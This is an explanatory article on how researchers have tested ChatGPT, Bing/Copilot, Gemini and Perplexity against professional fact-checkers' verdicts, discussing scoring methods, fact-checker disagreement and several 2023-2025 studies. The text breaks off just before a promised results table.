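# ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini as news fact-checkers, and the need for human verification

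## What checking a news claim involves and how chatbots are scored on it

ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in ordinary prose. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Readers and some journalists paste in a headline or social media post and ask whether it is true, although the chatbots' makers did not build them to check facts. Since 2023, researchers, broadcasters and fact-checking organisations have tested how good the answers are.

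Many of those tests compare the chatbots with professional fact-checkers, who work at news agencies, newspapers, charities and their own websites. Ryan (2026), in a count for Duke University's Reporters' Lab, found 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on June 1, 2026, down from a high of 464 in 2024. A claim is a statement, image or caption that someone can check against evidence, and a verdict is the label a fact-checker gives it, such as true, false or partly true. The reference verdict is the fact-checker's published verdict that researchers score a chatbot against. Human verification means that an editor or fact-checker examines the evidence before a verdict or story is published. The tests give some evidence of how much of that work a chatbot can take over.

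### The steps of a professional fact-check

Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, both checked a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay rise in 2022. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) recount in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* that congressional salaries had not changed since 2009, but a 2022 spending bill did increase the budgets for lawmakers' offices. The claim is fairly typical in that it was wrong as worded but had some basis in fact.

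Fact-checkers first have to choose which of thousands of claims to check. At the British charity Full Fact, one member of staff follows senior politicians' morning broadcast interviews while others search newspapers, websites and social media, and software flags repeats of claims the team has already checked. The choice depends on how prominent the speaker is, how often the claim recurs and how much harm it could do (Full Fact, 2025). As an example of a recurring claim, staff have seen people confuse the number of patients on health service waiting lists with the number of cases well over 50 times. Opinions are excluded because evidence can't settle them. According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), PolitiFact's criteria include whether a statement sounds wrong and whether a typical person would hear it and wonder if it is true. Doubtful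 claims are therefore much more likely to be chosen than ordinary ones, which matters a good deal when researchers reuse the results to test chatbots.

The checker then works out exactly what someone said and where the claim came from. Full Fact examines the assumption behind a claim as well as its figures, because a correct number can support a misleading point. Photographs and videos need different methods. Training described by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) covers reverse image search (finding earlier copies of a picture), matching landmarks to maps and satellite images, reading the data stored in an image file, and looking up deleted pages in web archives. Journalists at the French news agency AFP also read the comments under a suspicious post for contrary information and never base a finding on an AI-detection tool alone, according to AFP's *How we work*.

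Fact-checkers contact people early in a check, and some of what they learn this way will not be on the web. Unless the source of a claim is obvious, Full Fact asks the claimant for it before gathering its own evidence, which also gives that person a right to reply. It consults outside experts on subjects its staff do not know well. FactCheckNI, in Northern Ireland, follows up any sources the claimant offers but does not hold back publication if the claimant never replies.

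According to *How we fact check*, Full Fact aims to use at least two sources for the central claim, unless only one relevant source exists, and prefers data tables and legal documents to press releases. In the congressional case, that would mean using pay records and the text of the spending bill.

A PolitiFact reporter finishes the research, including calls to the speaker and to experts, before anyone decides the rating. At the site's Georgia partner, the reporter only recommended a rating, and a panel of veteran editors debated it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How does PolitiFact Georgia's Truth-O-Meter work?* reports that the research can take anywhere from hours to several days or longer. Full Fact heads its articles with a conclusion in words, so a researcher scoring a chatbot against Full Fact has to translate that conclusion into a label.

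A second person reads everything before publication. At Full Fact, another researcher does this, sometimes with the director if the subject is politically sensitive. At FactCheckNI, the editor assesses the draft and another colleague reviews it.

After publishing a fact check, Full Fact asks the people who made the false claim to correct it. Full Fact's *After we fact check* describes how the Daily Express and the Conservative politician Richard Holden both declined to correct a claim that 100,000 more migrants a year would enter Britain under Labour. The newspaper corrected it only after the press regulator IPSO had ruled in Full Fact's favour. Fact-checkers also make mistakes. Under Full Fact's *Feedback and corrections* rules, staff review every piece of feedback, a senior colleague reviews it again, and staff mark any resulting change on the article. A verdict may therefore change after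 a researcher has copied it into a dataset.

### What a chatbot does with the same claim

If a chatbot has no web search, or does not use it, it checks the pay-rise claim without opening any document. It generates a verdict word by word from patterns learned in training. If the training text included many articles about congressional pay, or the Snopes article itself, the verdict will probably be right. The chatbot generates its reasons the same way, so a bill number or date in them can be made up.

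A model's training also stops at a cutoff date, so it doesn't cover later news. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could judge claims about events after its cutoff. They used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023, through the developer interface, which may behave differently from the public app. The model saw one claim at a time without other context and, while role-playing various American adults, rated how believable it was on a scale from 1 to 7. True claims scored on average 0.77 points above false ones. The gap was 1.27 points where the model had general knowledge of the topic, but only 0.28 on the 108 false claims for which it reported no factual basis. The model gave a rating every time, but on the newest topics its ratings did little to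 separate true claims from false ones. The role-play makes this a loose stand-in for a fact-check, and another model had written all the false claims.

With web search, the system turns the question into search queries, fetches pages and adds passages from them to the text the model is working on. The model then writes an answer, usually with links. This removes the cutoff problem but adds new ways to fail. The search may return a poor page, or the model may misread a good one. The model may also attach a link that does not support the sentence beside it. Sourcing errors include these unsupportive links as well as missing or wrong citations.

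The search may also find the Snopes article, in which case the chatbot is repeating a fact-check it looked up. That is a good outcome for the reader, but it spoils the test for a researcher who wants to know whether the chatbot could have checked the claim unaided. The same problem arises when a chatbot answers from memory, whenever the published fact-check is older than the training cutoff. *In Generative AI We Trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2023) partly avoids this problem by using newly written statements, whose exact wording was unlikely to be in the training data. But others had already debunked the false stories behind those statements before 2021.

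An ordinary chatbot answer covers the middle of the professional procedure, the evidence and the verdict. When the chatbot answers from memory, it covers only the verdict. Neither way of answering includes a call to the claimant or a review by a second editor.

Two of the three products changed names while the research was going on. Microsoft launched its chatbot inside the Bing search engine in early 2023, and papers from that year call it Bing AI, Bing Chat or Sydney. It became Copilot in November 2023, as Kuznetsova and colleagues note in their paper. Google's Bard, which first ran on a model named LaMDA, became Gemini in February 2024. Gemini is also the name of Google's family of models, so a result for "Gemini 2.5 Flash" through the developer interface is not a result for the Gemini app. ChatGPT has kept its name, but OpenAI has replaced the models inside it many times.

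The products also differed in their access to recent information. *News Verifiers Showdown* (Caramancion, 2023) compared ChatGPT, Bing AI and Bard in May and June 2023, when the standard ChatGPT versions had no information from after September 2021 and browsing was only a trial feature for GPT-4. Bing AI and Bard could both search the web. To make the comparison fairer, Caramancion used only news items from before the cutoff, but Bing AI and Bard could still search for information about them. A score from any of these studies means little unless the reader knows the model version, the date, and whether the researchers used the public product or the developer interface.

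### Verdicts, news questions and false premises

Researchers put at least three different tasks to chatbots under the heading of fact-checking, and the pay-rise claim can serve for all of them.

In a verdict task, the user presents a claim, such as that Congress voted itself a 21 percent rise, and asks whether it is true, false or partly true. Caramancion's test had this form, with 100 items and three permitted answers. Kuznetsova and colleagues asked whether each of 25 statements was true, false or borderline. They determined the correct answers from expert knowledge and cross-checked them against scientific sources or fact-checking sites. Scoring only requires checking whether the chatbot's label matches the reference verdict. The wording of the prompt matters, however. Caramancion's prompt forced a choice among the three labels, so a chatbot could not abstain by refusing to answer or saying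 that the evidence was insufficient, even though abstaining is sometimes correct.

When a user asks a chatbot a news question, such as "What happened to congressional pay in 2022?", there is no claim to check and no single label for the answer to match. Someone has to read the whole answer and judge its facts, quotations, omissions and sources. An answer can be right about the salaries but cite a page that does not mention them. Error rates from such audits depend heavily on how serious a fault must be before reviewers count it.

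A false-premise question assumes that a false claim is true, such as "Why did Congress vote itself a 21 percent pay rise?" To pass, the chatbot must reject the premise without being asked. A chatbot that labels the claim "false" on request may not correct a user who assumes it, because the question calls for an explanation of motives and the model's training rewards answers that fit the question. An unhelpful refusal usually counts as a failure in a verdict task, but some scoring schemes are more lenient on false-premise questions, where refusing at least avoids spreading the story. A score of 70 percent on one of these tasks is therefore almost no help in predicting scores on the others.

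### Accuracy, macro F1 and the system that always says "false"

The usual measure for verdict tasks is accuracy, the share of claims on which the chatbot's verdict matches the reference verdict. Accuracy is easy to understand, but a program can score well without checking anything. If 76 of 100 claims are false, 20 are mixed and 4 are true, a program that answers "false" every time has an accuracy of 0.76.

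Macro F1 exposes the trick. It starts from two questions about each label. Of the claims the system called false, what share were false? That is precision, here 76 out of 100, or 0.76. Of the claims that were false, what share did the system find? That is recall, here 76 out of 76, or 1. The F1 score for the label combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for "false" is 2 × 0.76 × 1 / 1.76, or about 0.86. The program never correctly identifies a mixed or true claim, so its F1 for each of those labels is 0 by convention. Macro F1 is the average of the three scores, (0.86 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 0.29.

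For comparison, an invented system that assigns different labels to different claims labels 62 false (56 correctly), 29 mixed (12 correctly) and 9 true (3 correctly). Its F1 scores are 0.81 for false, 0.49 for mixed and 0.46 for true.

| System | False claims found (of 76) | Mixed claims found (of 20) | True claims found (of 4) | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
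| Tries to discriminate | 56 | 12 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The useless program scores higher than the second system on accuracy but much lower on macro F1, which gives the more sensible ranking. But macro F1 also has a weakness when there are so few true claims, because those four account for a third of the score. If the second system mislabels one more of them as mixed, its accuracy falls by 0.01 and its macro F1 falls from 0.59 to 0.54. On small test sets, a difference of that size between two chatbots may result from only one or two claims.

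The proportions in the example are close to real ones. ClaimReview is a standard format in which fact-checking organisations tag their articles so that search engines and social platforms can read the claim and the verdict. Guo and colleagues took 214,646 claims from the ClaimReview database, which 236 organisations had checked in 51 languages between January 2019 and April 2024, and sorted the many local ratings into three groups. Of these claims, 76.3 percent were false (including "misleading" and "mostly false"), 19.4 percent were unclear (including "half true" and "missing context") and 4.3 percent were true. A program that always says "false" would have an accuracy of 0.76 and a macro F1 of 0.29 on this collection. An accuracy of 76 percent on a random sample of these claims would therefore not, by itself, be evidence that a chatbot can tell true claims from false ones.

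That mix reflects which claims fact-checkers select, and it varies between them. Lee and colleagues found that 28.65 percent of Snopes's articles ended in a rating of true or mostly true, against 10.95 percent at PolitiFact. Researchers can also balance their sample. With equal numbers of false, mixed and true claims, the always-"false" program falls to an accuracy of 0.33 and a macro F1 of 0.17. Accuracy figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if the mixes are similar. A chatbot that tends to rate claims as false will score well on fact-checkers' claims but could wrongly reject many statements on a newspaper's front page, where most are true.

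### How often fact-checkers agree with each other

All of these scores treat the reference verdict as the truth. But fact-checkers have to decide what the claim meant, which evidence counted and which label fitted, and two competent teams can decide differently. Snopes rated the claim about the congressional pay rise False. PolitiFact agreed that salaries had not changed but gave some weight to the larger office budgets and rated it Mostly False. A chatbot that answered "false" would be right by Snopes's verdict but wrong by PolitiFact's if the scale separated the two labels.

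Lee and colleagues searched for such pairs systematically. Among 11,639 Snopes articles from January 2016 to August 2022, their software found 749 whose claim PolitiFact had also checked, and 521 of those (69.6 percent) had the same rating. They then read the 228 mismatches by hand. Snopes's larger set of labels, which includes "miscaptioned" and "satire", caused 98 of them. In 59, the two sites had stressed different aspects of the claim, and in 57 the claims themselves differed slightly. Another 13 were due to timing. On April 9, 2021, for example, Snopes gave an "unproven" rating to a story that the rapper DMX had taken a Covid vaccine days before a heart attack, and three days later PolitiFact called it false.

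That left one outright contradiction. Ben Carson, the surgeon and later Republican politician, had written in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, so it rated a claim about Carson's words Mostly True, while PolitiFact took it to mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

One contradiction in 749 is reassuring about the profession, but a study that copies labels from a website makes none of these adjustments by hand, so differences in ratings can still affect its test scores. A chatbot that reproduced every Snopes rating would score only about 70 percent against PolitiFact on those claims, or about 75 percent without the 57 pairs that did not really match.

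Fact-checkers disagree mostly about statements in the middle of the scale, between plainly true and plainly false. Markowitz and colleagues compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements that Donald Trump made as president. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the Post's database of false and misleading statements. The two agreed only moderately on how false a statement was, with a correlation of 0.45 (where 1 would be perfect agreement). They came close to full agreement on the most blatant falsehoods, but the Post's ratings for PolitiFact's "half true" statements looked almost random. The near-perfect agreement on plainly true or false statements deserves some caution, because the Post's database held no statements it had judged true, so the comparison could catch few of the possible conflicts. An earlier study by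 Chloe Lim, which Lee and colleagues summarise, also found that fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods in statements by the 2016 presidential candidates, but agreed much less on statements in between.

Agreement falls further when checkers do not pick the claims themselves. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers each research the same 207 articles, which Facebook's systems had flagged for checking, and classify them as true, misleading, false or can't tell. All three gave the same answer for 49.3 percent of the articles, only two agreed on 42.0 percent, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7 percent. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.38. The checkers' ratings on a finer accuracy scale correlated less for political articles (0.56)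 than for the rest (0.69).

The checkers worked alone, without the editors' panel or second reader who would normally catch a stray judgement, so the figures probably understate what organisations achieve. They still provide a rough benchmark for chatbots. Going by those percentages, any two of the three checkers agreed on about 63 percent of the articles, so a chatbot that matched one of them that often would be agreeing with that person about as much as another checker did.

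## The first comparisons of ChatGPT, Bing and Bard, 2023 and 2024

Researchers and journalists began testing chatbots against professional fact-checks in spring 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's launch. The companies have since replaced every model in these early tests, so the scores do not show how well today's products perform. In the best-known test, scores ranged from 62 to 71 percent. That is close to the 63 percent rate at which pairs of fact-checkers agreed in the study by Allen and colleagues, but it is hard to tell how much of the chatbots' scores came from checking the claims.

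### One hundred old news items

Caramancion ran this comparison of ChatGPT, Bing AI and Bard from mid-May to mid-June 2023, apparently on the public products. Caramancion tested ChatGPT twice, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. The 100 items came from independent fact-checkers such as PolitiFact and Snopes. The fact-checkers' ratings fell into four groups, but Caramancion merged "partially true" with "partially false" because the two are often hard to tell apart. This left the three permitted answers.

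| System | Correct out of 100 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 71 | 62 to 80 |
| Bing AI | 64 | 55 to 73 |
| Bard | 64 | 55 to 73 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 62 | 52 to 72 |

The mean score was 65.25. Caramancion took GPT-4's lead as a hint that newer models are better at separating fact from deception, but also called the differences "not significant" without reporting a statistical test.

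The paper gives the scores but not the intervals. A score on 100 items is an estimate of how a system would do on all the similar items that Caramancion could have picked, and another hundred would have produced a somewhat different number. The usual approximation for the uncertainty is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. For GPT-4 this comes to 0.71 ± 0.09. The paper does include a standard error of 1.97 points, but that figure describes how the four systems' scores spread around their mean. It has no bearing on how far each score depended on the choice of items.

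GPT-4 and Bing AI answered the same items, so GPT-4 may really have been better even though their intervals overlap. A more sensitive test uses only the items that one system got right and the other got wrong. GPT-4 finished seven ahead. If there were only nine such items and GPT-4 got eight of them right, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.04). If there were eleven and GPT-4 got nine right, the difference would not be significant at the conventional 0.05 level. The paper prints only the totals, so the actual number is unknown, but two products that each got about a third of the items wrong probably differed on many more than eleven, in which case the lead could easily be luck. With separate items for each system, a researcher would need about 700 per system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 71 and 64 percent.

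Later researchers have been more cautious with samples of this size. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used 2,100 questions for its main results and a separate set of 100 false-premise items per model. It treats the results from the smaller set as only suggestive, partly because the items covered just four days of English-language news.

A bigger problem with the 2023 scores is that the paper does not state how many of the 100 items were true, false or mixed, or which kinds each system got wrong. Random guessing among three answers would earn about 33 points, and all four systems scored well above that. But if 65 of the items were false, a program that always answered "false" would have matched the four systems' average score, and collections of fact-checks often contain a larger share of false claims than that. An article from Caramancion's university, Poling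 (2023), in *Eye on AI*, reported that the results showed AI to be good at detecting fake news. That might be true, but showing it would require a separate score for the false items.

All the items dated from before ChatGPT's September 2021 cutoff, so fact-checkers had probably published most of the verdicts by then too, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have learned some of them. Bing AI and Bard could have looked them up. Anyone with a search engine could probably have found nearly all the answers in an afternoon, so 36 misses out of 100 is a poor result for a system with web search, if it did search, which Caramancion did not record. Bing AI also scored below GPT-4, although Kuznetsova and colleagues describe Bing Chat as built on GPT-4. The gap may be noise, or poor search results or Microsoft's instructions to the model may have made the answers worse.

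Some of the controls listed in the paper could not have worked as described. Caramancion reports identical hardware for all the systems and a ban on updates during the test, but the chatbots ran on OpenAI's, Google's and Microsoft's servers, and any of these companies could have changed its product without notice. Caramancion also tested the four systems at different times, leaving a week between one system's test and the next.

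The paper's other main conclusion is that human fact-checkers remain more reliable, but no human took the test. The fact-checkers had supplied the answer key, so they would automatically have scored 100. A fair comparison would have given the same items to a second team of professionals who had not seen the published verdicts, and that team would also have lost points wherever it reached a different verdict. The conclusion may well have been right in 2023, but this experiment could not have disproved it. Caramancion did acknowledge that the agencies can be wrong, and that a wrong verdict would unfairly count against a chatbot.

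Caramancion also told Poling that AI can do in minutes or seconds what takes a human fact-checker hours, and that it explains the basis for its conclusions. The experiment tested neither claim, because Caramancion deliberately left out response times and scored only the label. A correct "false" with an invented reason would have earned a full point.

The scores depended heavily on the test's design. Kuznetsova and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Caramancion in which ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 judged every item correctly, but the sample was small and the test allowed only two answers. With more items and a third answer, the same model scored 62.

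### PolitiFact's trial of ChatGPT

PolitiFact's reporters ran a smaller test at about the same time and, unlike Caramancion, described ChatGPT's mistakes. In *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, Abels (2023) chose 40 PolitiFact claims covering a range of subjects and ratings. The reporters used a free ChatGPT account, which in May 2023 ran on GPT-3.5 without web search, and asked two questions about each claim.

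ChatGPT gave the same rating as PolitiFact on half of the 40 claims. On the other half it made a mistake, declined to answer or reached a different conclusion, although Abels found that it was rarely completely wrong. With so few claims, the interval around 50 percent is roughly 35 to 65 percent, so the result is compatible with Caramancion's 62 percent for the same model. PolitiFact's six-rating scale also made the task harder.

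Some of the claims PolitiFact tested were only weeks old. ChatGPT had no information about the RESTRICT Act, a bill that PolitiFact had written about in April 2023, and rated a claim about it incorrectly. It also confused a new Florida bill from Governor Ron DeSantis with an older one. But it correctly rejected the claim that the sun prevents skin cancer, which PolitiFact had checked that same month. The model could not have learned that verdict from PolitiFact's article, but the medical facts had been in print for decades. The date of a claim therefore matters less than the date of the evidence needed to check it.

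Other errors had nothing to do with the cutoff. PolitiFact had rated a claim that George Washington ordered smallpox vaccinations for his troops "Mostly True", because he did have them inoculated by variolation, an older method. ChatGPT rated it "False" because smallpox vaccines did not yet exist. The two ratings differ in how literally they read the claim, and some human checkers might agree with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT made a plain mistake on a claim about oil reserves in the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, where it produced the right data but got the arithmetic wrong and so reached the opposite conclusion. It also found no evidence for a statistic on overdose deaths, even though it cited the study the statistic came from.

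ChatGPT's ratings were also inconsistent. PolitiFact had found no evidence for two invented quotations, one attributed to Kamala Harris and one to the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, and had rated both "False". ChatGPT also found no record of either, but it called the Harris quotation categorically false and declined to rate the Greene one. The reporters sometimes got two different ratings when they asked the same question twice. This adds another source of chance to the score of any test that asks each question only once, as most of the early ones seem to have done.

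PolitiFact had an interest in the result, since its article opened by asking whether fact-checkers would be next to lose their jobs to machines, but it published all of ChatGPT's responses so readers could judge them. David Corney, a data scientist at Full Fact, told Abels that people who don't already know the answer will struggle to judge whether to trust ChatGPT's. A 50 percent match rate is of little use to readers who can't tell which answers match, and ChatGPT's replies included no links to help them.

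### Disputed topics in three languages

Kuznetsova and colleagues tested only two chatbots, but varied the language of the prompt and the source given for the statement. They wrote 25 statements, five each on Covid-19, Russia's aggression against Ukraine, the Holocaust, climate change and LGBTQ+ debates. For each topic, three statements were false (one of them a conspiracy theory), one was true and one was borderline, meaning partly true but misleading. Each statement appeared in English, Russian and Ukrainian, with five versions in each language. One version gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to US officials, Russian officials, US social media users or Russian social media users. That made 375 prompts for each chatbot.

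The researchers typed all the prompts by hand into the public versions of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and Bing Chat, running on GPT-4. They finished within one week, before the first version of the paper appeared in December 2023. They opened a new chat or refreshed the page for every prompt so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Five people coded the replies, with good agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8, where 1 is perfect).

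| Language of the prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), correct | Bing Chat (GPT-4), correct | Bing Chat, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79% | 66% | almost none |
| Russian | 70% | 70% | 14% |
| Ukrainian | 68% | 66% | 10% |

Averaged over the languages, ChatGPT was right on 72 percent of prompts and Bing Chat on 67 percent. Kuznetsova and colleagues called ChatGPT's result "high performance" in their 2023 preprint, but said it showed "high potential" in the journal version a year later. The later wording is better, because 15 of the 25 statements were false and a program that labelled every statement false would have scored 60 percent.

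The first research question was how the chatbots handled each type of statement, but the written results give accuracy only for all three types together. The totals do show that ChatGPT did more than call every statement false. Each chatbot received 125 prompts in English, 75 of which contained false statements. ChatGPT got about 99 right, so even if it identified every false statement, it must have been correct on at least 24 of the 50 true and borderline prompts. Bing Chat got about 83 right, which would require only eight correct answers on those 50, but it may have done much better on them and worse on the false ones.

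Bing Chat's accuracy figures by language are easy to misread because a failure to answer, which the coders recorded for refusals and nonsensical replies, lowers accuracy just as a wrong verdict does. In Russian, Bing Chat was correct on 70 percent of prompts, gave no answer to 14 percent and was wrong on 16 percent. In English it almost always answered, and about 34 percent of its verdicts were wrong. Among the prompts it answered, it was right about 81 percent of the time in Russian, 73 percent in Ukrainian and 66 percent in English. ChatGPT followed the more familiar pattern and did best in English, the language with by far the most training text. It answered more often than Bing Chat in Russian and Ukrainian, but made more mistakes in those languages than in English.

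All of these differences rest on 25 statements. Asking about each one five times with different speakers gives 125 answers, but these provide much less information than answers about 125 different statements would, since a chatbot that misjudges a statement once will often misjudge it again. If the 79 percent came from 25 independent answers, its confidence interval would run from about 63 to 95 percent. In a regression that estimated the effects of language, chatbot, topic and speaker together, Kuznetsova and colleagues found that none had a statistically significant effect on whether a verdict was wrong. However, non-answers were more likely from Bing Chat, for prompts in Russian or Ukrainian, and on the Holocaust and the war in Ukraine. The researchers suggest that the companies had restricted answers on sensitive subjects.

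Several of the reference labels are also debatable. The researchers classed "Volcanoes contribute to climate change as much as humans" as borderline, so a chatbot lost the point for calling it false, even though volcanoes emit only a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide that people do. They also classed as borderline the statement that gas chambers were the cruellest form of murder at the time of the Holocaust. This is at least partly a moral judgement, and many fact-checkers would decline to rate it. There were five borderline statements in all, so two doubtful labels could shift a chatbot's score by several points.

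The effect of naming a speaker was small. Kuznetsova and colleagues looked at how the wrong labels were spread over the five versions of each statement, where an even spread would put 20 percent on each. ChatGPT showed no consistent sign of bias against Russian officials. Statements attributed to them accounted for 27 percent of its errors in Ukrainian but only 15 percent in English, where US officials and Russian social media users accounted for 23 percent each. ChatGPT made only about 26 errors in English, so the difference between 15 and 23 percent is about two errors. Bing Chat's results also varied by language, with Russian officials accounting for 22 percent of its errors in English and 14 percent in Russian.

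The prompt also asked whether the statement was a conspiracy theory, and attribution had a clearer effect on the answers to that question. Naming US officials as the source made wrong answers significantly less likely, mostly because the chatbot was less likely to label a statement a conspiracy theory when it was not one. A fact-checker might reasonably consider the speaker when judging motives, but whether a statement describes a secret plot does not depend on who repeats it.

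ChatGPT answered the conspiracy question correctly for 81 to 86 percent of prompts, depending on the language, which Kuznetsova and colleagues found surprisingly high. However, only five of the 25 statements were conspiracy theories, so if the figure covers all 25, a program that always answered "no" would have scored 80 percent. Bing Chat scored 76 percent in English but only 36 percent in Russian and 26 percent in Ukrainian, mostly because it didn't answer the question, often while answering the others in the same prompt.

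The researchers also asked a third question, whether each statement was misinformation, which can be an honest mistake, or disinformation, which someone spreads on purpose. The prompts contained nothing about the speaker's intent. ChatGPT's most common response in English, in 27 percent of cases, was that the statement could be either. The researchers had asked for one label but judged this answer more accurate than the choice they had offered. Bing Chat gave it in only 2 percent of cases and usually picked a label confidently without explaining why.

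The study has the same limitation as Caramancion's. The researchers scored the label but, as they acknowledge, did not check the facts in the explanation. Their prompts were also long and full of definitions, unlike anything an ordinary reader would type.

### The 2024 British general election

Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024), of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, used plainer questions and a live news event in *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*. Between June 24 and July 3, 2024, in the last days before the British general election, they put 100 questions to the public versions of ChatGPT-4o, Google Gemini and Perplexity, a smaller company's chatbot built around web search. They did not test Copilot, but they note that two campaign groups, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, had questioned it about Swiss and German elections in late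 2023 and reported a "systemic problem" of errors and evasive answers.

Forty-eight of the British questions were about claims that Full Fact or the news agency PA Media had checked, such as whether a Labour government would mean a £2,000 tax rise for every working family. Another 45 covered procedure and basic facts, such as the date of the election, and seven were about party policy. The researchers compared each answer with the published fact-check or an official or news source. They ignored small errors if the main point was right.

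Gemini answered only 10 of the 100 questions. It replied to the rest with one of three stock messages recommending Google Search, most likely because Google had restricted election topics. Even if all ten answers went to procedural questions, at least 35 of the 45 procedural questions got no answer, although most had an uncontroversial answer on a government website. Two of the ten answers were wrong and one was partly correct, so at most seven were correct. That is at most 7 percent of all the questions, or 70 percent of those Gemini answered, and neither figure measures what the underlying model could have done. The refusals spared voters some errors but didn't help anyone trying to check a claim. Later tests with false news stories found far fewer refusals.

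The other two chatbots answered almost everything.

| Result for 100 questions | ChatGPT-4o | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78 | 83 |
| Partly correct | 13 | 4 |
| Incorrect | 8 | 13 |
| No answer | 1 | 0 |

Perplexity gave more correct answers than ChatGPT-4o, but also more incorrect ones. If a partly correct answer earns half a point, the two score almost the same, at 84.5 and 85. A reader mainly worried about being misled might prefer ChatGPT-4o, which gave eight wrong answers to Perplexity's thirteen, but that difference is also too small to be reliable on 100 questions.

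These numbers are higher than those from 2023, but they do not show that chatbots had become better at fact-checking. More than half of the questions were not fact-checks, and a question about how many seats there are in the House of Commons is much easier than one about a disputed tax figure. Simon and colleagues note that differences in difficulty will have influenced the results, but they do not give separate scores for the two kinds of question. ChatGPT-4o got at least one of the 52 other questions wrong, so at least 27 of its 78 correct answers were on the 48 checked claims. Its accuracy on those claims could therefore have been as low as 56 percent. The equivalent minimum for Perplexity is 32 out of 48, or 67 percent.

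Perplexity made one of its worst errors on a procedural question, when asked who was standing in the Welsh constituency of Blaenau Gwent and Rhymney. It correctly named the Labour candidate, Nick Smith, but got all the other names wrong and seems to have made most of them up. The constituency was new, which may explain why the search found little, but a voter would have seen a list that looked complete. ChatGPT-4o named Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party, a post he had left in May. It stated this as confidently as the names it got right, and Simon and colleagues found the same confidence in wrong answers generally.

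Perplexity also confused patients with cases, a mistake Full Fact's staff know well. It confirmed Labour's claim that 7.5 million people were on hospital waiting lists in England, but that was the number of cases. The main list held about 6.3 million people. The BBC had presented the same data in a similar way in 2023, so a chatbot that draws on reliable news sites could easily repeat the mistake and cite them as sources.

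Scoring whole answers also involved judgement. Simon and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o whether the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey had abseiled down a building during the campaign, which he had not. The reply began with "Yes" and listed his other stunts before mentioning that there was no record of him abseiling. They scored it as correct but only partly direct, although a reader who stopped after the first sentence would have got the wrong answer. They were stricter on the question about party leaders, marking ChatGPT-4o's answer incorrect because of Yousaf even though it had named three leaders correctly. They present this as an example of how subjective such scoring is.

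The task affected the results even more than the scoring did. In April 2024, the Reuters Institute reported on a test in which researchers asked chatbots for the latest headlines in ten countries. The business version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, returned something other than news more than half of the time, and Bard did so 95 percent of the time. A few months later, ChatGPT-4o did far better on the election than that study would have suggested.

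Web search made the election test more realistic than the earlier ones, because the chatbots had to deal with claims only days or weeks old. It also gave them access to the answers, since Full Fact and PA Media had already published the fact-checks behind the 48 claims. ChatGPT-4o included sources in 70 of its answers. Of its 247 links, 38 went to Full Fact, more than to any other site. Perplexity relied more on the BBC and Parliament's website, but Full Fact was its fourth most common source, with 23 of 496 links. On many of the checked claims, the chatbots were probably repeating the verdict that the researchers scored them against.

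## Fifteen models against six thousand PolitiFact verdicts

A chatbot that finds a published fact-check can score well without checking anything itself, as probably happened in the British election test. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on a much larger scale, with 15 models and about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. The models rated the claims using memory alone, web search, or summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Most did badly from memory and very well with the summaries, which included PolitiFact's verdicts. The paper came out as a preprint in November 2025 and was published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

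### The claims, labels and models

DeVerna and colleagues collected 24,611 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to October 2024 and drew a random sample from each year. They dropped the few claims for which at least one model gave no usable answer, which left 6,137.

| PolitiFact label | Meaning | Claims in the test |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing important left out | 639 |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification | 910 |
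| Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context | 907 |
| Mostly false | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts | 929 |
| False | Not accurate | 1,931 |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | 821 |

The models could also answer "not enough information". Each prompt contained the label definitions, the claim and the name of whoever made it, but not the date. Some claims are almost impossible to rate without a date, such as a statement that unemployment is at a 50-year low.

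DeVerna and colleagues accessed the models through developer interfaces, not the public apps, and did not test Copilot. The OpenAI models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, versions of both with web search, and two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, which generate lengthy reasoning before answering. The study also tested four versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The newest OpenAI model dates from March 2025.

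### Memory, reasoning and web search

The scores below are macro F1. The curated evidence is a set of six summaries. The search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each share a row with the ordinary version of the same model.

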